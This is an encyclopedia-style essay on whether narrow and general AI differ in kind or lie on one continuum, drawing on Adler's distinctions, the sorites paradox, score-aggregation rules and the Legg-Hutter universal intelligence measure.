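# Narrow AI and General AI: Can a Difference in Kind Lie on One Continuum of Progress?

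## Narrow AI, general AI and the question of one continuum

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs well only on a fixed task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, performs well across a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody prepared it for. Researchers disagree about how the two relate. Some hold that general AI differs from narrow AI in kind, so building a better chess program brings nobody closer to it. Others hold that the two terms name regions of one spectrum, and that AI systems can become less narrow by small steps until they count as general. The disagreement affects whether past progress in AI can be used to predict when general AI will arrive, and whether there would be any warning.

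Definitions of general AI differ on how wide a range of tasks a system must handle and how well it must do them. A 2025 Google DeepMind statement, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) relies less on comparison with humans and describes a general system as one that can apply what it has learned in contexts very different from any it has encountered. When a narrow system's task changes slightly, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it. Neither definition requires unlimited ability, which Goertzel points out humans also lack.

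Generality here means the number and variety of tasks a system can handle, regardless of how well it does any one of them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general.

### Where the terms came from

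The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted to build something like human general intelligence, so they had little need for a name for it. That changed once the systems in practical use all turned out to be specialists. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 of an era of "narrow AI", meaning systems that perform one useful function at human level or better, and used "strong AI" for the opposite. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books.

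"Strong AI" was an awkward counterpart to "narrow AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly disparaging for a program like the chess computer Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis of John Searle's about whether machines have minds. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and asked friends for a less controversial title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2005, and a conference series followed from 2006. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article.

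### Four examples

One practical way to compare AI systems is to ask what it takes to give them a new task.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the standard example of narrow AI. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how such programs work, using the later Stockfish as its model. The program describes a position *s* by a list of features φ(*s*) that people have chosen, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score *v* = φ(*s*)·*w*. It then searches a vast tree of possible moves, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and picks the move that leads to the best score against good replies. Nearly all of the program's chess knowledge came from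 human experts, and programmers would have to replace most of it to make the program play another game.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, needs much less human help. Its designers gave it the rules of a game and no other knowledge of it. In place of the handmade score, AlphaZero has a neural network with two outputs for each position: a probability **p** for every possible move, and an estimate *v* of the final result. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search, and the search yields improved move probabilities **π**. When a game ends with result *z* (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

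(*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result, the middle one pulls the network's move choices toward those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. With nearly identical settings, this procedure reached superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, and AlphaZero did not lose a game to Stockfish in a 100-game match. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. That is true of the algorithm, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and each copy is narrow, since the one that plays chess cannot play Go.

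GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, can take on a new task without retraining. Earlier language models typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of each task to do it well. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 only an instruction, sometimes with worked examples, and left its 175 billion parameters unchanged. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with a few dozen. The last score matched the best models that had been trained specifically for the test and also couldn't look up answers. GPT-3 could also translate, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, but it did badly at some other language tasks, including judging whether one statement follows from another.

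GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an agent that carries out long tasks by operating software itself. Its jobs include laying out a printed circuit board, drafting a tax return and formatting a legal contract, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists research mathematics. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce that figure to 186. Its test scores are high but vary widely: about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of everyday computer use and 41.4% on a test of business automation.

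Deep Blue is narrow AI by any definition, but researchers disagree about language models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, thinks AGI arrived when machines began to handle language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Goertzel classed the language models of 2023 as narrow AI with an enormous scope. In his view, they cover the tasks that people have already put on the internet, a range that is wide but closed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

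### Three meanings of "continuum"

People who say that narrow and general AI do or do not lie on a continuum may mean any of three things.

One is a **common scale**, a single measure that allows every system to be compared. Chess has one in the Elo rating, which is calculated from game results and which Silver and colleagues used to compare AlphaZero with Stockfish. General agents can be rated on chess too. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games, which is a good club player's level and far below the best chess engines. Most people who call Astra more intelligent than a chess engine have another scale in mind, one that also includes work on contracts and circuit boards. Such a scale requires someone to decide how much each of these counts relative to chess.

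Another is a **development path**, the series of designs and methods through which people build later systems from earlier ones. DeepMind developed AlphaZero from AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, and removed the parts that exploited the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaZero took almost nothing from Deep Blue's line of programs about how to judge a position. GPT-3 belongs to a different family, the transformer language models, which had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in the few years before it. Astra's makers combined large-scale pre-training, the method used for GPT-3, with reinforcement learning, a broad class of methods for learning from rewards that includes AlphaZero's self-play. It is debatable whether that makes AlphaZero an ancestor of Astra or only a distant relation, but Deep Blue's handmade chess features clearly led to neither of the language models.

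The remaining sense is a **progress curve**, the value of a chosen measure plotted against time or an input such as computing power. Chess programs improved steadily for two decades after Deep Blue. AlphaZero's rating rose from the level of random play to above Stockfish's in four hours of training. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and found that, on most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with size. With Astra, the shape of the curve depends heavily on the measure. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system finds its way around unfamiliar environments, OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, which may account for part of that gap. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9.

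One of these senses can apply where another does not. Stockfish and AlphaZero, for example, share a rating scale but have very different designs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a related point about speed, which is that a forecast of explosive growth in machine intelligence needs a common scale, since otherwise there is no quantity to grow. Someone could also reject any single scale of intelligence and still expect engineers to reach general AI by steadily improving the systems they have.

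### The disputed inference

The argument that general AI lies off the path of present progress can be set out in four steps.

1. General AI differs in kind from narrow AI.
2. So narrow and general AI do not share a continuum.
3. So trends in narrow AI do not forecast general AI.
4. So general AI will come either much later than the trends suggest or in a jump.

Few writers assert the whole chain in this form. Two things differ in kind, roughly, when one has something the other lacks altogether, though the philosopher Mortimer Adler drew finer distinctions. The starting premise resembles the well-known "core AGI hypothesis", Goertzel's name for the claim that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong powers of generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. His wording concerns the work of building such systems as much as the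 systems themselves, so the hypothesis is mainly a claim about the development path. He reports that most of the older AGI research community accepted some version of it, while many of those drawn to the subject by deep learning expect to reach human-level AI by improving current networks step by step.

The word "continuum" means different things at different points in the argument. It can mean a single scale that fits all systems, and a difference in kind might give a reason to doubt that such a scale exists. The claim about forecasting, however, concerns progress curves, and whether those curves carry over to general AI depends a good deal on the development path. A reader can accept that no single number ranks Deep Blue against Astra without accepting any claim about trends.

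### Opposite camps with a shared premise

The conclusion leaves open whether general AI will be late or sudden, and people with opposite expectations start from the same premise.

Sceptics use the distinction between narrow and general AI to argue that general AI is far off, or at least further off than the headlines suggest. Goertzel wrote in 2007 that researchers in the 1960s had expected programs like Deep Blue to be big steps toward machines that really think, but that narrow programs had supplied useful tools and insights without being steps toward such machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) follows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in listing the belief that narrow and general AI lie on one continuum among the fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. Such sceptics need not think general AI impossible, and Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build it.

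Some of those who fear AI conclude instead that if general ability is a different kind of thing, steady progress on narrow tasks may give little warning before it appears, and the change could then be very fast. They can also cite the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is the best-known advocate of a sudden arrival. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with him and expects fast but continuous change.

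People who see one spectrum reject the premise that narrow and general AI differ in kind. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as engineers refined and combined their methods. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny any sharp break, arguing that every intelligence, including human intelligence, is narrow in some ways and general to some degree. But they also reject a single scale of intelligence, because there are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them against each other. In their view, narrow and general AI differ by degree, but along so many dimensions that no single number could rank a chess program against a chatbot.

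## How a difference in kind can rest on a difference in degree

Most differences in kind do not rule out a shared continuum, which weakens the argument that general AI lies off the path of present progress because it differs in kind from narrow AI. Mortimer Adler explained why two things can differ in kind and still share a continuum in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, a 1967 book about how humans differ from other animals. His distinctions apply to any two things.

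### Degree, kind and threshold

According to Adler's *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, such as the angles that a triangle has and a circle doesn't. One such property is enough, and finding more only makes us surer of the difference. Things that differ in kind can also differ in degree in other ways, so listing similarities between a narrow system and a general one does not refute a difference in kind.

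Clark's *Aquinas on the Relationship Between Difference in Kind and Difference in Degree* (1975) presents an older way to mark the contrast. Some white things are whiter than others, but all animals are equally animals. Much of the dispute about AI concerns whether generality comes in degrees, as whiteness does, or is all-or-nothing, like being an animal.

Some differences in kind are merely apparent. Adler's 1966 lecture *The continuity of nature* argues that animal species look like separate kinds because the forms between them are missing. If interbreeding filled the gaps, only differences in degree would remain.

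Other differences in kind are real but superficial, which for Adler means that an underlying difference in degree explains them. People can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but all three consist of the same molecules and differ only in the degree to which those molecules move. A superficial difference can still be important, since ice can support a person's weight and water can't.

A difference in kind is radical when it comes from something in one thing's makeup that the other lacks, so no threshold on an underlying scale adequately explains it. Adler hesitated to give even one example from physics or from life below the human level, because he expected that someone could find an underlying difference in degree in any case he chose.

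The philosopher Judith Economos put these definitions into symbols in a paper for the RAND Corporation, *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968). Let *P* be a property that comes in degrees, θ a threshold on it, and *Q* a property that a thing either has or lacks. Then *x* and *y* differ superficially in kind when

*P*(*x*) ≥ θ and *P*(*y*) < θ, and this explains why *x* has *Q* and *y* does not.

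In this usage, an adequate explanation states a sufficient condition. A large amount of *P* could be necessary for general ability without being sufficient, in which case it would not adequately explain that ability. Perhaps only very large models can be general, but size alone does not make them so. The difference between narrow and general AI would then still be radical with respect to size.

| Difference | Condition | Example with a general system *x* and a narrow system *y* |
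|---|---|---|
| In degree | Both have *P*, and *x* has more | Both handle varied tasks, and *x* handles more of them |
| Merely apparent difference in kind | Both have *P*, the gap is wide, and nobody knows of a case in between | Nobody has yet built the systems in between |
| Superficial difference in kind | Only *x* has *Q*, and a threshold on *P* explains why | Only *x* can learn a task from an instruction, because only *x* is large enough |
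| Radical difference in kind | Only *x* has *Q*, and no threshold on *P* adequately explains why | Only *x* can learn a task from an instruction, and *y* could not do so at any size |

### Two labels on one scale

A difference in kind is compatible with a single scale. Suppose that *x* measures how general a system is and can take any value from 0 to 1. Each value is labelled either "narrow" or "general", with 0 labelled narrow and 1 labelled general.

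Let *s* be the point where the unbroken run of narrow values starting at 0 ends. (Formally, *s* is the least upper bound of the values *x* for which everything from 0 to *x* is narrow.) Every value below *s* is narrow, and general values occur either at *s* itself or arbitrarily close above it. Any interval around *s*, however short, therefore contains both labels, so the label switches abruptly at *s* even though *x* passes through *s* without a gap. Mathematically, no continuous function maps an interval onto two separate points.

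If systems switch from narrow to general at 0.6 on a scale of progress, for instance, a system at 0.5999 is narrow and one at 0.6001 is general. An engineer could turn the first into the second with a tiny improvement. So someone can consistently say that general AI differs in kind from narrow AI and that both lie on one scale.

The argument assumes, without proving, that the scale *x* exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any single quantity of this sort measures intelligence. The argument also doesn't prove that the label matters. In many countries the law treats people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, though they are hardly different from the day before. For a superficial difference in Adler's sense, crossing the threshold has to bring about some further property *Q*.

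Some writers doubt that general AI comes with any such property. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) argues that AGI marks no discontinuity in AI systems or their effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI would therefore have no implications for businesses or policymakers. In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), Toner recommends that people who expect a sharp change name the milestone that would trigger it, such as AI that does all AI research by itself or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Each of these milestones is a candidate for *Q*, and each could have a different threshold.

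### Boiling water

Adding numbers to Adler's example of water also shows how one change can be both abrupt and gradual. A kilogram of water at 20 °C is heated in a cylinder, under a piston that keeps it at normal atmospheric pressure. Warming it by one degree takes about 4.19 kilojoules (kJ), so it reaches 100 °C after about 335 kJ. It then stays at 100 °C while it boils, and turning all of it into steam takes another 2,257 kJ. One litre of water becomes roughly 1,700 litres of steam.

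| Heat added (kJ) | Temperature (°C) | Share turned to steam | Volume (litres, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 335 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 899 | 100 | 25% | 430 |
| 1,463 | 100 | 50% | 850 |
| 2,592 | 100 | 100% | 1,700 |

The water's volume jumps when plotted against temperature, from about one litre at 99 °C to about 1,700 litres at 101 °C, but there is no jump when it is plotted against heat added. While the water boils, the share of steam after *H* kilojoules is *f* = (*H* − 335)/2,257, and the volume in litres is about (1 − *f*) + 1,700*f*. Each extra kilojoule turns a little under half a gram of water into steam and adds about three quarters of a litre.

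However, the curve bends sharply at 335 kJ. The volume barely changes during the warming phase, so someone who extended the line from that phase alone would badly underestimate the later volume. A gradual change can still surprise people who expect the old rate to continue.

Whether water changes abruptly from liquid to vapour as it heats up also depends on the pressure. Above about 218 times atmospheric pressure, water does not boil. We can heat it past 374 °C while its density falls smoothly, then lower the pressure until the cylinder holds ordinary steam. The water starts and ends in the same states as before, and these still differ in kind by Adler's definition, but the liquid never turns abruptly into vapour.

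Anyone who claims that general ability will appear suddenly therefore needs to specify whether they mean relative to calendar time, money, computing power or model size. The same progress can be gradual relative to one of these and steep relative to another. For example, a one-kilowatt heater takes about 38 minutes to boil the water away, while a heater a hundred times as powerful takes about 23 seconds.

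### Where there is no sharp line

The two-label argument gives every value exactly one label, but ordinary words rarely divide cases so precisely. The sorites paradox (from *soros*, Greek for "heap") illustrates this. If one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap, then a million grains do not make a heap.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A system that can do one task is not general, and if a system that can do *n* tasks is not general, one more task will not make it general. So no number of tasks is enough. If we instead start with a general system that can do a million tasks and remove one task at a time, the same reasoning leads us to conclude that a system that can do only one task is general.

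Both conclusions are absurd, so the obvious response is to reject the premise that one more task never makes a difference. In classical logic, rejecting it means accepting that for some *n*, a system that can do *n* tasks is narrow and a system that can do *n* + 1 tasks is general. Few people believe such a number exists. This is the two-label argument with whole numbers in place of an interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) describes several proposed solutions.

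Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, accept that there is a sharp line but say that nobody can know where it lies. They hold that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and nobody can survey all of that use. This view keeps ordinary logic intact, but critics find it mysterious how usage could fix a boundary that nobody can find.

Supervaluationists hold that the meaning of a vague word leaves some cases undecided. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "general" range from 400 to 600 tasks. Then it is true that a system that can do 900 tasks is general, but neither true nor false that a system that can do 500 is. It is also true that systems become general at some number of tasks, because this holds for every acceptable cut-off, even though no particular number is the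 right one. Critics reject the theory because it lets a claim that something exists be true when nothing in particular makes it true.

Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees. In a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz developed, "if A, then B" is fully true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, it falls short of full truth by the difference between them. If "this system is not general" falls evenly from fully true at 400 tasks to fully false at 600, each one-task step is 99.5% true, but 200 of these steps lead from a truth to a falsehood. Critics ask where these numbers come from. They also point out that some cases are hard to rank, such as two reddish patches that differ in both hue and brightness. AI systems that differ in both breadth and skill raise the same problem.

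Contextualists think the boundary moves as people make their judgements. In Diana Raffman's version, someone who goes through a series step by step switches labels at some point and immediately becomes disposed to give the last few items the new label too, so the boundary is never between the two items they are comparing. Something like this may happen with AI when people who come to regard a new model as general decide that its predecessor was general as well.

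All of these accounts preserve the distinction between clear cases. Day differs from night even though twilight lies between them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that twilight itself has no exact starting moment. Similarly, Deep Blue remains narrow however unclear the boundary between narrow and general AI is.

Vagueness makes some disputes pointless. The encyclopedia separates cases that a better test could settle from cases that no inquiry could settle. A test could settle whether GPT-6 Astra can do an unfamiliar office job, but whether doing 85% of such jobs is enough to make it "general" may have no answer until someone chooses a definition. People who learn that their dispute is of the second kind have reason to become less confident, whichever side they took.

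Disagreement about where to draw the line can also turn many sharp steps into one smooth curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with the word "tall". With a single fixed cut-off, the chance that a man counts as tall jumps from 0% to 100% at that height. If the cut-offs instead vary around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the chance is about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. If people hold different cut-offs for AGI, the share who say it has arrived could rise just as gradually, even if each person changes their mind suddenly.

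### Approaching a region without a border

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the cofounder and chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, compared progress toward AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. A driver hundreds of miles away can head for the Bay Area without knowing exactly where it begins. Passengers may disagree on the outskirts about whether they have arrived, but by the middle of San Francisco it is clear that they have.

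A border can be vague even when crossing it brings a large change. Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, makes a similar comparison with a holiday in New York. From far away, the travellers easily agree to buy plane tickets. As they get closer, they argue about whether they meant the state or the city, and then Brooklyn or Broadway. The post concludes that widespread argument over whether AGI has arrived shows that it is very close. One commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like. This is a good reply, because people can disagree about a vague idea however far off it is. The travellers can tell they are near New York by the distance they have covered, and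 the corresponding evidence for AI is what the systems can do.

Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks the word gave a useful sense of direction while AI systems were still outside it. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, since they meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so Toner thinks the word now mostly causes confusion. Because their abilities are very uneven, they could satisfy different definitions years apart. Even so, Toner accepts that the original ChatGPT of 2022 was general in a way that earlier AI systems were not. We can stop using the word for the cases in the middle and still distinguish a chatbot from a spam filter.

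### What would make the difference radical

If general AI differed only superficially in kind from narrow AI, both would lie on one underlying scale. A radical difference would be a reason to doubt that they do, because no amount of what the two have in common would explain what general systems can do.

Economos found radical difference hard to define, because the definition as it stands seems to hold between any two things. Every object has the property of being that very object, and every physical object occupies a place and time that no other object does. No threshold explains these differences, so two copies of one chess program running on two computers would differ radically in kind. Economos thought that Adler could probably avoid this result by restricting which properties count. Anyone who says that general AI is radically different therefore has to name the property that makes it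 so.

The properties in Adler's own examples also mark a weaker division than the textbook ones. An odd number cannot become even, but Economos noted that a man with two arms already differs in kind from a man with one. Two AI systems may differ in kind only as these two men do, in which case the system without the property could gain it in the next upgrade.

Economos's other worry was that differences in kind may depend on the model people use to describe things. A gas has a temperature and a single molecule does not. This seemingly radical difference arises because physicists define temperature only for large collections of molecules. Similarly, one researcher might give Deep Blue a score of zero for translating French, while another might say that the question does not apply to a machine that takes only chess positions as input. The machine is the same in both cases, but under the first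 description it is at the bottom of a scale that also includes GPT-3, and under the second it is not on the scale.

Adler thought that evidence from machines could settle whether humans differ radically from other animals. Brain research could not, because it would only show that a brain is necessary for thought, which everyone already accepted. Descartes had challenged his opponents to build a machine that could hold a conversation on any subject, and Alan Turing later proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the person. In a 1967 lecture, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (Adler, reprinted in 2007), Adler argued that a machine that succeeded at this game would prove that matter can think, and the human difference would then be superficial. Repeated failure would only make a radical difference more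 probable.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) describes a study of nearly 500 people in which language models passed a version of the test. Each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, or fifteen in a repeat of the experiment, and then tried to pick the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions included a human character to play, and 36% of the time when they didn't.

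By Adler's standard this result suggests that the difference is superficial, but it is not the best evidence for that. Judges took the 1960s chatbot ELIZA for the human in 23% of its conversations, and GPT-4o, a much more capable system, in 21%. Ben Bergen, who co-wrote the study, says that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. The range of work that language models now do is better evidence of whether a machine can cope with open-ended questions.

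Adler's test does not carry over directly to narrow and general AI, because both are software running on physical computers and the question of an immaterial part does not arise. A radical difference would instead mean that general ability depends on a component or mechanism that narrow systems lack altogether, and that no increase in what they already have could replace it. Even a missing component might not be enough. Adler believed that the human brain has a speech area with no counterpart in other animals, but in *Intellect* he declined to say whether this made the human difference radical.

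One useful experiment is to keep a design fixed, increase a single quantity and see whether a new ability appears. If it does, the increase was sufficient for that design, and the difference is at most superficial. Brown and colleagues came close to this experiment with their eight models, which shared a basic design and mostly improved smoothly with size. Their results show little sign of a radical difference between a small language model and GPT-3.

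The case for a radical difference is stronger between Deep Blue and GPT-3. Faster chips would have made Deep Blue better at chess, but no amount of speed would have made it translate a sentence, so the difference is radical with respect to search speed. Some other quantity might still connect the two, such as the variety of material a system learns from. To test that idea, researchers would need to train the same kind of network on steadily more varied material, starting with chess alone, and see how the range of its abilities changed.

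The best evidence for a radical difference would be an ability that stayed absent however much engineers enlarged existing systems, but appeared as soon as they added a new component. Even then, if smaller versions of the component gave less of the ability, the component's size would itself be a scale, and a threshold on that scale might explain the difference.

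## What it takes to measure all AI systems on one scale

To place every AI system on one scale, someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts, and pick a rule for combining the scores. Each choice can change which system ranks first. These choices matter most in comparisons between specialized and general systems, which are largely what the dispute over narrow and general AI is about.

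### An example with three systems

Suppose systems A, B and C take tests in board games, writing and housework, each marked from 0 to 100. A is a specialist and scores 100, 0 and 0. B scores 40 on each test. C scores 90, 70 and 5.

| Way of combining the scores | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 33 | 40 | 55 | C |
| Average with 90% of the weight on board games and 5% on each of the others | 90 | 40 | 85 | A |
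| Plain average, with housework split into three kinds of task | 20 | 40 | 35 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 40 | 32 | B |
| Lowest score | 0 | 40 | 5 | B |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which for C is the cube root of 31,500, or about 32. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, so it suits people who think a general system must have some competence everywhere. The plain average suits people who think good writing can make up for bad housework. In the row where housework is three kinds of task, the systems are unchanged, but C's weakness counts three times because cooking, cleaning and laundry are counted separately.

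These rules shade into one another. The power mean of scores *x*, *y* and *z* is

*M* = ((*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ + *z*ᵖ)/3)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the plain average, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Very negative values of *p* give roughly the lowest score, and very large ones roughly the highest. B and C swap places when *p* is about 0.31, and we can't determine from their scores whether to use a value above or below that.

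Some comparisons do not depend on the rule. If system D scores 95, 75 and 40, it is at least as good as B and C at everything, so it ranks at least level with them under any rule in which a higher score never lowers the total. When two systems are each better than the other at some task, either can rank higher if almost all of the weight is on a task at which it is better. A and D are such a pair, because A is better at board games.

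Stockfish is better than GPT-6 Astra at chess and Astra is better at other tasks, so Astra ranks higher only if chess has a small enough weight. A general system ranks above a specialist under every weighting only if it also matches the specialist at the specialist's own task. Whether it does depends on the test conditions, since an agent that can operate software could match Stockfish by running it.

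### A scale that includes every task

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence", took this route with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that psychologists had given and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

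Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in *E*

- The agent π is anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess with a reward for winning is one environment.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
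- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The length depends on which idealised computer, or "reference machine", runs the program.

The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and every extra bit needed to describe the environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

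There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. A test that treated both continuations as equally good would not reward the intelligent guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

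Deep Blue scores very low on this scale. It plays chess superbly, but chess takes a long program to describe and so has very little weight. If the description took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add less to the total than a tiny improvement in an environment whose description took 20 bits. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

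The crude program can also improve by small steps. In one simple environment, the agent earns a reward whenever it changes its action from the previous turn. The original program can't learn this because it doesn't record its previous action, but a version with a slightly longer memory can. Another version, which looks two rewards ahead, can learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one next turn. Each version can exploit nearly everything its predecessor could, and more, so its score is higher. If this scale were sound, narrow and general systems would lie on one continuum in a straightforward sense.

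No program can compute *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a usable test. An approximate test could generate random programs, treat each as an environment, and weight the agent's results by program length.

The dependence on a reference machine is a deeper problem. Any such machine can run a program that imitates any other, so changing machines alters each *K* by at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing machines could change the ranking of agents, although they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

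Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They start with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine used to define it. They then describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. On a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. By a similar method, they show that any agent a computer can run, including a chess program or an agent that does nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score on some machine.

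These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require the machine to imitate some standard machine using only a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard. The proof doesn't rule out that every sensible choice ranks GPT-3 above Deep Blue. It does show that the ranking depends on the choice of machine as well as on the mathematics of the measure.

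Leike and Hutter also proved that once every task is included, all comparisons between agents depend on the rule. Over all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. D beat B and C under every rule only because the example was limited to three kinds of task. If we added an environment that rewards B's mistakes, D would no longer beat B under every rule.

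A usable scale therefore has to leave tasks out. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) does this by defining a system's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within stated limits on resources such as computing power, memory and time. Calling a system general is then incomplete until we state the tasks and the limits, much as calling a town near is incomplete until we say what it is near to. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI, as we should expect if that status depends on a cut-off.

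### Measuring how a system acquires skill

The proposals so far give credit for performance, regardless of how a system achieved it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects that engineers can give a system any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. A system scores higher if it can learn a wide range of tasks, very different from those it has met before, with little built-in knowledge or practice.

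This explains why chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn, which would have worked for many other skills too. Deep Blue's programmers did most of the learning for it. Chollet says that people who credit such a program with intelligence confuse the program with the process that produced it. AlphaZero would rate higher because one procedure learned three games from their rules, though it had to play itself an enormous number of times.

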